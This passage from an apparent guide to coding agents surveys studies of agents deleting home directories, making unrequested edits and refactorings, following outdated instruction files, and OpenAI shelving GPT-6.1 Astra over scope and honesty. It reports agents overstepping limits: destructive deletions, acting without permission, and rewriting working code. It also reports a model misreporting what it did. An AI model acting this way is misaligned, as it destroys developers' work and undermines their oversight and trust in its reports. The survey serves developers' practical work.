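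Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* gives a different account of the last step, in which the check correctly identified the home directory as dangerous, but the test's clean-up step reused the same variable and deleted the directory. In both accounts, the agent tested deletion code on a real home directory when an empty folder would have been enough.

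The junk files in `/tmp/` were still there afterwards. Guillemot had many of his own files on GitHub, and Codex pieced together others from Git data, session logs and fragments on the disk. Tom's Hardware reports that he had no daily backup but got most of his data back.

Similar accidents had happened before. Docker, which makes software for running programs in isolation, describes a case from November 2025 in which Claude Code created a folder named `~` by mistake and later tried to remove it with `rm -rf ~`. In a shell, `~` means the user's home directory, so the command targeted that instead. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) recorded another case, in which the command was `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. In July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 tried to redefine the home directory as a temporary folder and then deleted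 the real home directory. Most of these happened when users had given Codex full access without a sandbox.

These cases don't show how often this happens either, and it is probably rare. But an agent that deletes the wrong folder can destroy work that was never saved anywhere else, while a leftover script only wastes a minute of the developer's time. This is why the sample instructions above have the agent list leftover files, although Anthropic's suggested prompt has it remove them. For developers who want Opus 4.6 to be careful, Anthropic advises telling it to ask before deleting files and not to discard unfamiliar files that may be work in progress.

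### Clearing the two files from the task service

Suppose the developer has moved the export code to `services/task_export.py` and removed pandas. The first command in the table now gives this list, where `M` marks a changed file and `??` a file that Git does not track:

```
 M routes/tasks.py
?? EXPORT_SUMMARY.md
?? services/task_export.py
?? try_export.py
```

Both stray files are worth skimming before they are deleted. The summary might mention that the export writes due dates in UTC, which belongs in the pull request description. The script might test a task whose title contains a comma and so needs quotation marks in a CSV file. That check is worth turning into a proper test in `tests/`.

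The developer can then add the real feature to Git and preview the deletion:

```
git add services/task_export.py
git clean -n -- EXPORT_SUMMARY.md try_export.py
```

The preview should name only those two files. Replacing `-n` with `-f` deletes them, and Git cannot restore them because it never stored them. If the developer skipped `git add` and ran `git clean -f` without file names, Git would also delete `services/task_export.py`, which contains the CSV export.

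## Keeping edits within the request

With the stray files gone, the task service's patch consists of a new file, `services/task_export.py`, and some changes to `routes/tasks.py`. An agent that opens the routes file to add a web address for the export may also rename variables, add checks or reorganise functions that already worked. Researchers call changing more than the task needs over-editing. Session logs reveal it only where a developer complained of overreach, but the patch can also reveal edits that drew no complaint.

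*When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) gives the extreme example of a Python function with a bug in one line. Correcting that line is enough to pass all five of the function's tests. GPT-5.4's version also passed them, but it deleted five lines and added 60 to check the inputs, convert data types, mask missing values and resample a curve. The researchers gave the function to 20 models, five times each. Among the models that passed every time, the median number of added lines ranged from 2 to 60, and newer models did not always make smaller edits than the ones they replaced.

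### Why a large patch may be fine

Zhu, Lim and Kan knew the smallest possible repair because they had planted the bug themselves. In a real project nobody knows the smallest repair, so the obvious alternative is to compare the agent's patch with the fix a developer wrote.

*Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) compared the successful patches of 28 systems on SWE-bench Verified with the developers' fixes. All 28 systems changed more lines than the developers on average, and the median system changed 122% more. The largest figures are misleading. Four systems changed more than 11 times as many lines as the developers, but at least 79% of each system's successful patches included edits to tests or bug-reproduction scripts.

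A reviewer may want some of those lines. In the task service, a 20-line test for titles that contain commas makes the patch longer but improves it. A one-line change to an existing web address barely affects the length but could break another program that uses that address.

### Taking out one change at a time

Goel and colleagues, whose count of leftover scripts appeared in the previous section, therefore asked whether each change was necessary. Their method, Delta Residue Attribution (DRA), has four steps:

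1. They replay the session. The log lists the agent's edits but not the state of the files in between, so the researchers repeat the edits on the original files and record which step wrote each line. They keep a session only if the result matches the final patch exactly.
2. They split the patch into units. A unit is a block of neighbouring changed lines in one file, and a new file counts as one unit. Each unit is code, a test, documentation, configuration, or a comment or formatting change.
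3. They undo one unit, leave the rest of the patch in place and rerun the benchmark's tests. If a test fails, the unit is needed. If they all pass, it is unneeded.
4. They trace each unneeded unit to the last step that changed it, and note whether the agent was debugging or writing its fix at the time.

Suppose the agent made these changes to `routes/tasks.py`:

```
+from services.task_export import export_tasks

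 @app.get("/projects/<int:project_id>/tasks")
 def list_tasks(project_id):
-    tasks = task_service.list_for_project(project_id)
+    tasks = task_service.list_for_project(project_id) or []
     return jsonify(tasks)

+@app.get("/projects/<int:project_id>/tasks.csv")
+def export_csv(project_id):
+    return Response(export_tasks(project_id), mimetype="text/csv")
```

Removing the first or third of these three units breaks the export, so a test of the export would fail. The second unit adds `or []` to the existing task list, and the export works the same without it.

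The share of needed units is called necessity precision (NP). For a patch *P* with *n* units, it is

`NP(P) = (needed(u₁) + needed(u₂) + … + needed(uₙ)) / n`

where *needed(u)* is 1 if the tests fail without unit *u* and 0 if they still pass. If the whole export patch had nine code units and only the `or []` change were unneeded, its NP for code would be 8/9, or about 0.89.

The score depends on how the changes are grouped into units. All of `services/task_export.py` is one unit, so DRA would not detect an unnecessary function inside it. A successful patch with a single code unit always scores 1, since undoing that unit undoes the whole fix. Two changes that guard against the same error can both look unneeded, because the tests pass as long as either one remains.

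### How agents compare with developers

Goel and colleagues studied 7,660 Copilot CLI patches from 18 models. Most (6,728) were for SWE-bench Verified, where the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer.

Most of that difference comes from tests. The agents' total includes the tests they wrote, while the developers' total leaves theirs out. Without test files the ratio falls to 1.09, and for code alone it is 0.86, so the median model changed fewer lines of code than the developers did. Tests made up 61% of the extra edits and code 21%, and most of the rest was the documentation counted earlier. (The benchmark replaces the agent's test files with its own, so every test edit counts as extra.)

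Many of the added tests were useful. The researchers planted 1,962 small bugs in the patched code for 271 of the tasks. The agents' tests caught 68% of the bugs, compared with 46% for the existing tests in the same files and 77% for the benchmark's tests.

The agents averaged an NP of 0.887 on code, compared with 0.864 for the developers. Eleven models left less unneeded code than the developers, four showed no clear difference, and three versions of Gemini Flash left more.

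An average of 0.887 means that about 11% of the code units in a typical patch were unneeded. This understates how often a reviewer would see an unneeded unit, because the average gives every patch equal weight and more than half of the patches had only one code unit. Across all the patches, 3,987 of about 15,190 code units (26%) were unneeded, compared with 33% in the developers' patches.

Developers presumably had reasons for most of that code, so the tests must have missed some of what it does. To check for effects the tests missed, the researchers had GPT-6.1 Sol write short scripts that called the changed code, then ran them with and without each unneeded unit. Of the 3,559 agent-written units they checked this way, 89% changed the program's behaviour. The `or []` in the task service would too, if `list_for_project` returns nothing for a project that doesn't exist. The address would then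 return an empty list instead of `null`, so another program could no longer tell a missing project from an empty one.

In 36% of the 3,559 cases, the developer's fix behaved like the agent's patch with the unit included, so the agent had done something sensible that the tests did not cover. In 45%, the developer's fix behaved like the patch without the unit, and these are the clearest cases of unrequested changes. In about 11%, the unit had no visible effect, and the rest were mixed or matched neither version.

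The comparison between agents and developers depends on what counts as needed:

| A code unit is needed if | Agents' average NP | Developers' average NP |
|---|---|---|
| The tests fail without it | 0.887 | 0.864 |
| The tests fail without it, or it changes behaviour in the same way as the developer's fix | 0.925 | 0.970 |
| The tests fail without it, or it changes behaviour at all | 0.978 | 0.970 |

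The second check reverses the result, with 12 models below the developers and none above. But it uses the developer's fix as the standard, so any change the developer made that affects behaviour automatically counts as needed, while an agent's change must match the developer's solution. The third check has the opposite weakness, because unrequested changes pass as long as they do something. Agents therefore leave some unneeded code, but the data don't show whether they leave more than developers do.

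### Longer tasks and different models

The other 932 patches came from DeepSWE, whose long tasks mostly involve building features. Here code made up 58% of the extra edits and tests only 26%. Each patch had about six times as many units as on SWE-bench Verified. Average NP was lower for both groups, at 0.797 for agents and 0.785 for developers.

On DeepSWE, models that solved more tasks also tended to leave more unneeded code (a rank correlation of −0.59 between success and NP). SWE-bench Verified showed no such relationship. Developers who hand over large features can't assume that the most capable model will leave the least unneeded code.

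Models with similar success rates differed clearly in how much unneeded code they left. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 80.6% of the SWE-bench tasks and left 0.34 unneeded code units per solved task, while Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 81.4% and left 1.23. The harness mattered much less. When the same models ran in Claude Code or Codex CLI instead of Copilot CLI, their average NP changed by less than 0.01.

### Unneeded code comes from the fix itself

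Only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded code units in these patches came from debugging. The agents wrote 83% of these units while making what they presented as the fix, and another 11% while revising it.

The true figure for debugging could be somewhat higher, because a leftover that the agent later edited while making its fix is counted as part of the fix. Even so, telling the agent to clean up after debugging would leave most of the unneeded code in place. Stopping the agent as soon as its own tests pass doesn't help much either. In 3,031 sessions where the agent kept editing after that point, going back to the earlier version raised NP only from 0.700 to 0.710.

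In experiments by Zhu, Lim and Kan, models over-edited most when the bug was in the limits of a slice, such as `x[a:b]`, although they fixed 87% of these bugs. The researchers think a model can take a small mistake of this kind as a sign that the code around it may also be wrong. Models that reason at length before answering did not reliably over-edit less.

### Refactoring mixed into a fix

Some of the largest unrequested changes are refactorings. *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's patch for an issue about removing three lines of dead code. The patch restructured 16,881 lines across 89 files. In another project, the task was to increase a test timeout, and the maintainers had to tell the agent to keep its changes to a minimum.

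Tangled refactoring means restructuring code in the same patch as a fix or a feature. It makes review harder because the reviewer has to separate the lines that should change the program's behaviour from those that should not.

Tian and colleagues looked for it in 3,691 patches for 128 issues in Java projects, none of which asked for refactoring. Three harnesses and 12 models had produced the patches. Developers tangled refactorings into their fixes more often than agents did:

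| | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Patches with a tangled refactoring | 21.4% | 36.7% |
| Refactorings per patch | 0.66 | 1.75 |
| Different types of refactoring | 73 | 46 |

The agents' patches contained more types of refactoring than the developers' patches, but this difference is less meaningful than it looks because there were 3,691 agent patches and only 128 from developers. The greater variety also came mainly from one harness, SWE-agent. The patches from Agentless and OpenHands each had fewer types than the developers' patches. Agents most often gave part of an expression its own variable name, while developers most often moved code into its own method.

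Agent patches with a tangled refactoring had 58% lower odds of compiling, after the researchers controlled for task difficulty, model, harness and patch size. This is a correlation, but one of their cases shows how a refactoring can stop code from compiling. A Java class needed a second version of a method, with an extra parameter, but the agent added the parameter to the existing method instead. The parent class still required the original form, so the code no longer compiled.

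The researchers then had two language models judge whether each refactoring was necessary and safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro found at least one unnecessary or unsafe refactoring in 50% of the patches that contained any, and DeepSeek-V3.2 found one in 71%. These patches make up 11% to 15% of all 3,691. The gap shows how much the results depend on which model judges the refactorings.

In their remedy, RefUntangle, a model uses these judgements to mark each refactoring to be kept, repaired or removed, then rewrites the patch accordingly. Tian and colleagues tested it on patches that had failed to resolve their issue. The share that compiled rose from 19% to 38%, averaged over the two models, and about 3% then passed all the tests. A model that rewrites a broken patch may correct other mistakes along the way, so the gains may not all come from untangling. The experiment also doesn't show how often RefUntangle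 would break a patch that already works, which matters more to a developer with a working CSV export. The patches came from older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the rates may not apply to current models.

### Does it help to ask for small edits?

The simplest precaution is to tell the agent to change as little as possible, but the evidence on this conflicts.

Luo and colleagues grouped their 28 systems by whether the prompt asked for minimal changes. Systems with an explicit instruction changed 209% more lines than developers on average, and systems without one changed 191% more. The researchers conclude that such instructions barely help. But the systems also differed in their models and design, and some teams may have added the instruction because their agent wrote bloated patches. The comparison therefore can't show how adding the instruction to a given prompt would affect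 the size of the edits.

Zhu, Lim and Kan tested exactly that, though on much smaller tasks. They planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python functions and asked models to fix them. In half of the trials, the request also told the model to "keep as much of the original code as possible". They measured over-editing as

`excess = d(M, C) − d(G, C)`

where *C* is the faulty function, *M* the model's version and *G* the smallest correct repair. The distance *d* is the share of the code's tokens (names, operators and so on) that differ between two versions. In a function of 100 tokens, if the smallest repair changes one token and the model changes 21, the excess is 0.21 − 0.01 = 0.20.

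The extra instruction cut the average excess by about a third, from 0.195 to 0.131. It reduced over-editing in all 50 combinations of model and settings, and the share of correct repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points. For GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting, the excess fell from 0.299 to 0.159. Experienced programmers who compared pairs of repairs nearly always found the one with the lower excess easier to review.

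This is the better evidence that the instruction itself has an effect, because nothing else about the request changed. It is unknown whether the effect is as large in a whole repository. Goel and colleagues planned to test such prompts on repository tasks but did not run the experiment. The instruction takes almost no effort to add and did not make repairs worse, so it is worth including.

### Removing unneeded code afterwards

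Goel and colleagues also tested two ways of trimming a finished patch, neither of which requires the benchmark's hidden tests.

Test-based pruning reverts each changed code unit in turn and leaves it out if the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still pass. In a self-audit, a model is given the issue and the patch, and must justify each change or drop it. This was usually the model that wrote the patch, and otherwise a closely related one. In the table, the second of the three checks above determines which changes were needed.

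| | Test-based pruning | Self-audit |
|---|---|---|
| Patches covered | 2,495 | 6,345 |
| Unneeded units removed, out of every 100 | 67 | 36 |
| Needed units removed along with them | 78 | 19 |
| Share of all needed units removed | 10% | 4% |
| Patches that still passed afterwards | 89.1% | 98.2% |

Pruning finds almost twice as much unneeded code, but more than half of what it removes is needed. Most of these mistakes involve behaviour that no available test covers. In the task service, if nobody had written a test for titles with commas, pruning could delete the code that puts quotation marks around those titles.

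The two columns cover different sets of patches, because pruning requires a test that the agent left behind and that passes reliably when rerun, and fewer than half of the patches had one. In those patches, about 12% of the code units were unneeded, compared with 17% in the self-audit group. Pruning therefore had more needed units to remove by mistake, which makes it look worse in the third row. The fourth row largely corrects for this, and self-audit is still clearly safer.

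The researchers also tried removing only the units that both methods had selected, in 2,344 patches where they could run both. This removed 27% of the unneeded units, and 98.3% of the patches still passed. It was about as safe as self-audit alone but removed fewer of the unneeded units.

A third option is RECAP, a small model that Luo and colleagues trained on pairs of bloated and concise patches to shorten finished patches. Across four systems, it reduced the average patch from 242% more changed lines than the developer's fix to 4% more, while the number of solved tasks changed by between −4 and +24 out of 500. Those are net changes. With patches from OpenHands, for example, RECAP repaired 23 that had failed and broke 19 that had worked. Luo and colleagues also counted lines without judging which ones a reviewer would want, so RECAP may have removed some useful tests.

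General-purpose models did worse at the same job. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to shorten the patches, the patches became much smaller, but each system solved 29 to 44 fewer tasks. A developer who asks an agent to "make this patch smaller" should therefore rerun the tests and read what the agent removed.

### What to ask for in the task service

For a single feature, self-audit is the more practical remedy because it needs no special tools. The agent should report its findings without acting on them, since about a third of the changes that models dropped in the experiment were needed. The developer could add this to the request:

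```
Keep as much of the existing code as possible.
Do not rename, reformat or restructure code that already works. If the export
needs restructuring, stop and tell me what you would change and why.
```

When you finish, go through your diff. For each change to an existing file,
say in one line why the export needs it. List the changes you cannot justify,
but do not remove them.
```

The first line follows the instruction that Zhu, Lim and Kan tested, and the second paragraph adapts the self-audit. Nobody has tested this exact wording. In the diff shown earlier, the agent should be able to explain the import and the new address but would struggle to explain why the export needs `or []` in the existing task list.

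If the agent finds a good reason to restructure something, it can do so in a separate patch before adding the export. The reviewer can then check that the first patch leaves the program's behaviour unchanged and review the export on its own in the second.

### A model held back partly over scope

OpenAI has also treated staying within the request as a condition for releasing a model. On 28 September 2026, it said it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model intended for ChatGPT and Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". The model was also less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*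 reports that OpenAI gave no new release date.

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in tests the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission, and relied on external tools when this was unsafe. It was also less likely than before to reduce its effort when a task became difficult, which was an improvement. Jain described a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its limits. The request for the task service involves a small version of the same trade-off, because an agent that asks before restructuring anything will sometimes interrupt the developer over a change they would have approved.

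## Writing instruction files that agents follow

Some limits apply to every request. The developer of the task service wants application logic in `services/` and no summary files, whether the agent is adding an export or fixing a date. Repeating these limits in each session is tedious, so developers write them once in an instruction file.

Researchers have found little evidence that instruction files help agents complete more tasks. There is much better evidence that the files get agents to follow a project's rules, although how closely they follow them varies a lot with the rule and the task.

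### How the file reaches the model

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) describes how Claude Code finds its instructions. Claude Code reads the `CLAUDE.md` in the project's root folder when a session starts. It doesn't read `AGENTS.md` by default, but a team can import that file by adding the line `@AGENTS.md` to `CLAUDE.md`, which lets them keep one set of rules for several tools. Claude Code loads a `CLAUDE.md` in a subfolder only when it works in that subfolder.

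A nested file therefore suits conventions that matter only inside its folder, not rules that restrict code in other folders. Suppose `repositories/CLAUDE.md` contains the rule that only code in `repositories/` may query the database. An agent that writes a query in `routes/` may never open anything in `repositories/`, in which case it never receives the rule.

Developers can also keep a user-level file in their home directory, which applies to all their projects. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex CLI both put the user-level file, followed by the project file, into a single user message. Claude Code adds a preamble that includes the words "These instructions OVERRIDE any default behavior". The project's code reaches the model only as tool output.

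### What developers put in these files

*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 repositories. The median file had 485 words for Claude Code, about 336 for Codex and 535 for GitHub Copilot. Individual files vary widely in length and structure. For example, a Python library for biology has a file with 21 lines in three sections, while a project that develops agent tools has one with 329 lines in 74 sections.

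Most files cover testing (75.9%), implementation details (70.8%) and architecture (68.1%). Few mention security (14.8%) or performance (14.5%). Developers update the files often, but they usually add a little text and seldom delete any, so the files tend to grow.

Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues also scored the files with a standard readability formula, which gives lower scores to text with long sentences and long words. Most files scored as difficult or fairly difficult to read. The formula is meant for human readers of ordinary prose, so a low score may mean that colleagues will struggle to maintain the file, but it doesn't show that an agent will misread it.

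### Whether a file helps the agent finish the task

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 138 tasks from 12 little-known Python repositories whose developers had written instruction files. They tested Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, and Qwen Code with a small Qwen model. Each agent attempted each task once with no instruction file, once with the developers' file, and once with a file that a model had generated using the harness's setup command. The agents also attempted 300 SWE-bench tasks, with and without generated files.

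The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Generated files lowered it by 2% on the new benchmark and 0.5% on SWE-bench, also not significant differences. The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones when the two were compared directly (p = 0.038).

The cost of a task rose by 20% to 23% with generated files. With the developers' files, it rose by an average of about 19% across the four agents, ranging from roughly 6% for GPT-5.1 mini to 42% for GPT-5.2. Agents with an instruction file ran more tests, searched more and read more. GPT-5.1 mini also spent steps looking for the file and rereading it, although the harness had already put it in the context.

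Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report seemingly opposite results in *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*. They ran Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex on 124 merged pull requests from 10 repositories, once with the project's `AGENTS.md` and once without it. With the file, median running time fell 28.6%, from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, and median output fell 16.6%, from 2,925 to 2,440 tokens.

They did not measure whether the patches were correct. They inspected 50 of the tasks by hand to confirm that the agent had made a real attempt. This rules out giving up as the reason it was fast, but its patches could still have been wrong. Their findings therefore conflict with those of Gloaguen and colleagues on effort, but not on success.

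*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a third experiment, which ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 on 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 on 17, all from three Python repositories. The agents had no guidance, the full `AGENTS.md`, or a set of wiki pages to consult when needed. They attempted each task three times under each condition, and hidden tests scored the 288 runs.

| Guidance | Claude Code | Codex |
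|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Full `AGENTS.md` | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Wiki pages on demand | 55.6% | 52.9% |

These differences are too small to support a conclusion, but the experiment could have missed a large effect. Khatri calculated that it had only a 57% chance of detecting a true difference of 30 percentage points, and that detecting a 10-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks. Most tasks were so easy or so hard for a given agent that it passed or failed them regardless of the guidance.

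The failures he examined are more informative than the averages. In the near misses, the agent failed for reasons other than missing information about the project. In one case it built a whole compiler optimisation but got a detail wrong. In another it refreshed an expired login token after a request failed, when the task called for refreshing it beforehand. An instruction file would not normally cover the skills the agent lacked.

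### Why the three studies disagree

An instruction file can change the result only on borderline tasks, which the agent might either pass or fail. Khatri suggests that the earlier researchers may have picked tasks that were borderline for different agents. In his data, 6 of the 15 shared tasks were borderline for exactly one of the two agents. However, he says Gloaguen and colleagues used only Claude models, but they also used Codex and Qwen Code. The cost rose for Codex in their study too, so the choice of agent can't be the whole explanation.

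The tasks, instruction files and measures also differed. Lulla and colleagues used only pull requests with at most 100 changed lines, and only instruction files that described the project, its architecture and its conventions. In their study, output tokens fell, but the median total token count, which includes everything the model reads, hardly changed. Gloaguen and colleagues, by contrast, measured the full cost.

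The file's contents probably matter too. One of Khatri's repositories, opshin, has an `AGENTS.md` with a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. With that file, Claude Code ran the whole suite 2.4 times per run instead of 3.7, and its average time fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. This comes from only five tasks, and Khatri found the pattern after the fact. Still, a warning about slow tests could plausibly save time, and an instruction to test everything could plausibly make runs slower.

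Instruction files could still help the task service even though they had no effect on success in these experiments, where success means passing tests. The original export patch would have passed despite its three faults, so an instruction file that prevented them would not have raised the success rate.

### Whether the agent obeys the rules

Gloaguen and colleagues found that agents used tools far more often when the instruction file mentioned them. Agents used the package manager `uv` 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. For tools specific to a repository, the figures were 2.5 and fewer than 0.05. Overviews of the repository had less effect. Agents with an instruction file took no fewer steps to reach the first file that the real fix had changed, although Jin's module maps had shortened searches in his narrower tests.

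McMillan directly tested whether Claude Code follows instruction files, using 1,650 sessions on two TypeScript projects. A deliberately trivial rule required every new or modified function to begin with the comment `// @tracked`, and a program checked 16,050 functions for it. None of the 1,669 functions from sessions without an instruction file had the comment, so whenever it appeared, the agent was following the rule.

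In the main set of sessions, with Sonnet 4.6, McMillan varied four properties of the file:

| What varied | Share of functions with the comment |
|---|---|
| Length of 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Position of the rule in a 250-line file, from top to bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| One file, an added `AGENTS.md`, two more nested files | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
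| No contradictory rule, a contradictory rule in `AGENTS.md` | 63.7%, 64.1% |

In McMillan's experiment, the instruction file's length, contradictions, position and the number of files made no detectable difference to how well agents followed instructions. For length and contradictions, the evidence supports there being no effect. For position and the number of files, the results rule out only differences of more than about six percentage points. The result for length conflicts with Anthropic's documentation, which recommends fewer than 200 lines because longer files "reduce adherence". However, McMillan tracked only one rule, so the experiment doesn't show how well an agent follows fifty rules at once.

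Compliance depended far more on the task than on the file. Agents added the comment to 84.4% of functions when building a button and to 45.1% when refactoring a sidebar. The sidebar was the only task that mainly changed existing code, but McMillan can't tell from one such task whether that was the reason. With the same file, Sonnet 4.6 followed the instruction more often than the more expensive Opus 4.6 (67.7% against 54.9%).

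### Obedience over a session

Agents followed the rule less often as they wrote more code. With each additional function, the odds that the agent added the comment fell by 5.6% on average. For example, an agent with a 75% chance of adding the comment to the first function (odds of 3 to 1) would have a 63% chance ten functions later (odds of 3 × 0.944¹⁰, or about 1.7 to 1).

Results varied around that average by task and file type. There was no overall decline when agents added a login system. When they built an analytics dashboard, the decline was in component files, which define parts of the page. The share of functions with the comment in those files fell from 98% among the first three functions to 66% among the next twelve and 14% after that. The share stayed high throughout in page and layout files. When agents left out the comment, they typically first did so by the fourth function,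 and then went back to adding it about half of the time.

McMillan noticed the decline while analysing the data and had not planned to test for it, so the experiment should be repeated independently before anyone relies on the exact figure. Each session also consisted of a single request, so the decline occurred over the code written for one request and may look different in a long conversation with many requests. Compaction is an unlikely cause because the sessions were fairly short, but McMillan does not settle on a cause.

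It is unclear how far this result applies to other rules. The comment does nothing, no existing code contains it, and the agent has to add it to every function. A rule that exports go in `services/` is different because it applies only once or twice in a feature, usually when the agent creates the file, and the existing services provide examples. Rules that apply to every edit, such as not restructuring working code, are closer to what McMillan measured. The figure of roughly 64% suggests that an agent can fail to follow even a trivial rule, but it is not a reliable estimate for instruction files in general.

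An agent's assurance that it has read the rules is also weak evidence that it will follow them. In about a tenth of the Sonnet sessions, the agent explicitly mentioned the comment rule, but it still left the comment out of 28% of functions in those sessions.

### When the file is out of date

Following an instruction file does harm when its rules are wrong. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file and the code disagreed. For example, the file might require `print` for status messages while every module used `logging`. They used 16 such pairs of conventions and swapped the two conventions of each pair in some projects, so that a model's own preference could not decide the result. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol then added a feature to each project.

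The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%. In 79 of 80 runs, Claude Code mentioned the conflict between the file and the code in its final message but had still written the new code to match the file.

Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only two of its 80 runs. In 20 runs it rewrote the existing code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

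Xu and Wu repeated the experiment with one extra sentence in the user-level file. If a repository's documentation and code disagreed, the agent was to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" and point out each inconsistency in its final reply. With this sentence, 91.4% of choices followed the code, the rewriting stopped, and the tests passed in all 160 runs. Both agents also reported the conflicts every time.

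Xu and Wu attribute the problem to how models rank their inputs. Instruction files arrive as instructions, while code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority so that a malicious web page can't take over an agent. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because Xu and Wu never delivered the same rule in a different way.

In all 40 projects, the instruction file was outdated and the code was right. When a team is abandoning an old pattern, the code is outdated, and the same sentence would instruct the agent to copy that pattern. The team instead needs a rule that explicitly takes priority over existing code, which Zhu, Xu and colleagues found works well. A project can need both statements for different rules, but nobody has tested them together.

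### How often real files are wrong

Most file and folder paths named in instruction files are correct. Ghimire and Damian checked 41,090 of them and could not find 5.3%, but many of the missing paths were examples or build output. In a sample of missing paths reviewed by hand, 42% were real errors, which gives an error rate of about 2.2% (0.053 × 0.42). The rate for README files in the same projects was 3.5%. Developers fixed 61% of the paths that went out of date when code moved, mostly in the same commit as the move.

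Rules about which code may import what are less reliable. The code already broke 18% of them on the day developers wrote them, and Ghimire and Damian found that nearly all of the broken rules stayed broken. Such rules often describe the architecture a team wants, which is a legitimate use of the file, but an agent can't tell whether a rule describes a goal or the current code unless the text makes that clear.

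Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files never changed after the first commit. Even active teams can miss an outdated instruction. For 24 days, an `AGENTS.md` file in Codex CLI's own repository contained an instruction to update a document that no longer existed.

### Common mistakes

dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, drew up a list of six mistakes from 14 articles of advice for practitioners, then looked for them in the instruction files of 100 popular repositories. A language model flagged four of the six, and a researcher checked its answers. The other two depended on a simple count of lines or commits.

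| Mistake | Files | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating rules that a formatter or linter (a program that checks code style) already enforces | 58 | Two-space indentation and a limit of 80 characters per line |
| 200 lines or more | 42 | A file of 1,477 lines, including 22 on the product's features |
| Instructions for rare tasks | 29 | How to add a new operating system to a download tool |
| Only one commit | 24 | A generated file that nobody edited afterwards |
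| Contradictory instructions | 16 | New components go in `packages/ui/components` in one section and in `packages/components` in another |
| A reference to a document with no explanation of its purpose | 14 | A bare pointer to `docs/plugin-reorg.md` |

Where a researcher checked the cases, the table gives only the confirmed ones. This matters most for contradictions, where the researcher confirmed only 16 of the 28 files the model had flagged.

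The list collects practitioners' opinions, and dos Santos and colleagues did not measure whether any of these mistakes makes an agent perform worse. McMillan's results suggest that length is not a problem, at least up to 500 lines, and a file with only one commit may still be accurate. For anyone trying to avoid misplaced code, the clearest problem is a file that gives two folders for the same component, since the agent cannot obey both lines. A contradictory rule made no difference in McMillan's study, but that rule concerned comments, and one such result is not a good reason to leave contradictory folders in a file.

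### Writing and maintaining the rules

The evidence supports some parts of the following procedure better than others.

1. Write only rules that a reader could check against a diff. "Keep the architecture clean" is impossible to check, but "only files in `repositories/` may query the database" is easy. This is mostly sound practice. Ghimire and Damian could turn only 176 of the 357 sentences with import rules into checks against the code, so teams evidently write many rules that are hard to verify. A checkable rule can also become an automatic check later.
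2. State which source wins when the file and the code disagree. This step has the strongest support, from Xu and Wu's experiment and from the earlier trials of rules with a stated priority.
3. State locations and prohibitions plainly. The support here is indirect. Agents use the tools that a file names, and Ghimire and Damian cite a comparison, *Guardrails beat guidance*, in which prohibitions such as not refactoring unrelated code were the most helpful kind of rule. It is safer to add what the agent should do instead, given the Cursor user who banned `.md` files and got `.txt` files.
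4. Delete outdated lines. Xu and Wu measured the harm that such lines do. Reviewing the file regularly is ordinary practice, but the conflicts that agents list in their final messages make it easier, because they show which lines to look at.
5. Repeat the key limits late in a long session. Nobody has tested this. McMillan recommends scripts that put the rule in front of the agent again, on the basis of the decline he found. By hand, a developer can split a large feature into several requests and end each one with the one or two limits that matter most.

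Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to limit instruction files to what the README doesn't already cover, such as unusual conventions, and to avoid generated ones for now.

### A file for the task service

The team could save these seven lines as `AGENTS.md` in the root folder, with a `CLAUDE.md` beside it that contains only `@AGENTS.md`:

```
1. In new code, lines marked FIXED take precedence over existing code.
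   Do not rewrite old code to match them.
2. If any other line here is out of step with the code, do what the code does
   and list the conflict in your final message.
3. FIXED: Application logic, including exports, goes in services/.
   Create no new Python files at the repository root.
4. FIXED: Only files in repositories/ may query the database.
5. FIXED: Write CSV with Python's csv module. Ask before adding a dependency.
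6. Summarise your work in your final message, not in a file of any format.
   Keep temporary scripts in scratch/.
7. Each service module has a test file in tests/. Run pytest tests/ before
   you finish.
```

Line 1 separates the team's decisions from descriptions. Its second sentence is there because, in a quarter of Xu and Wu's runs without that sentence, Codex CLI rewrote working code to match a file.

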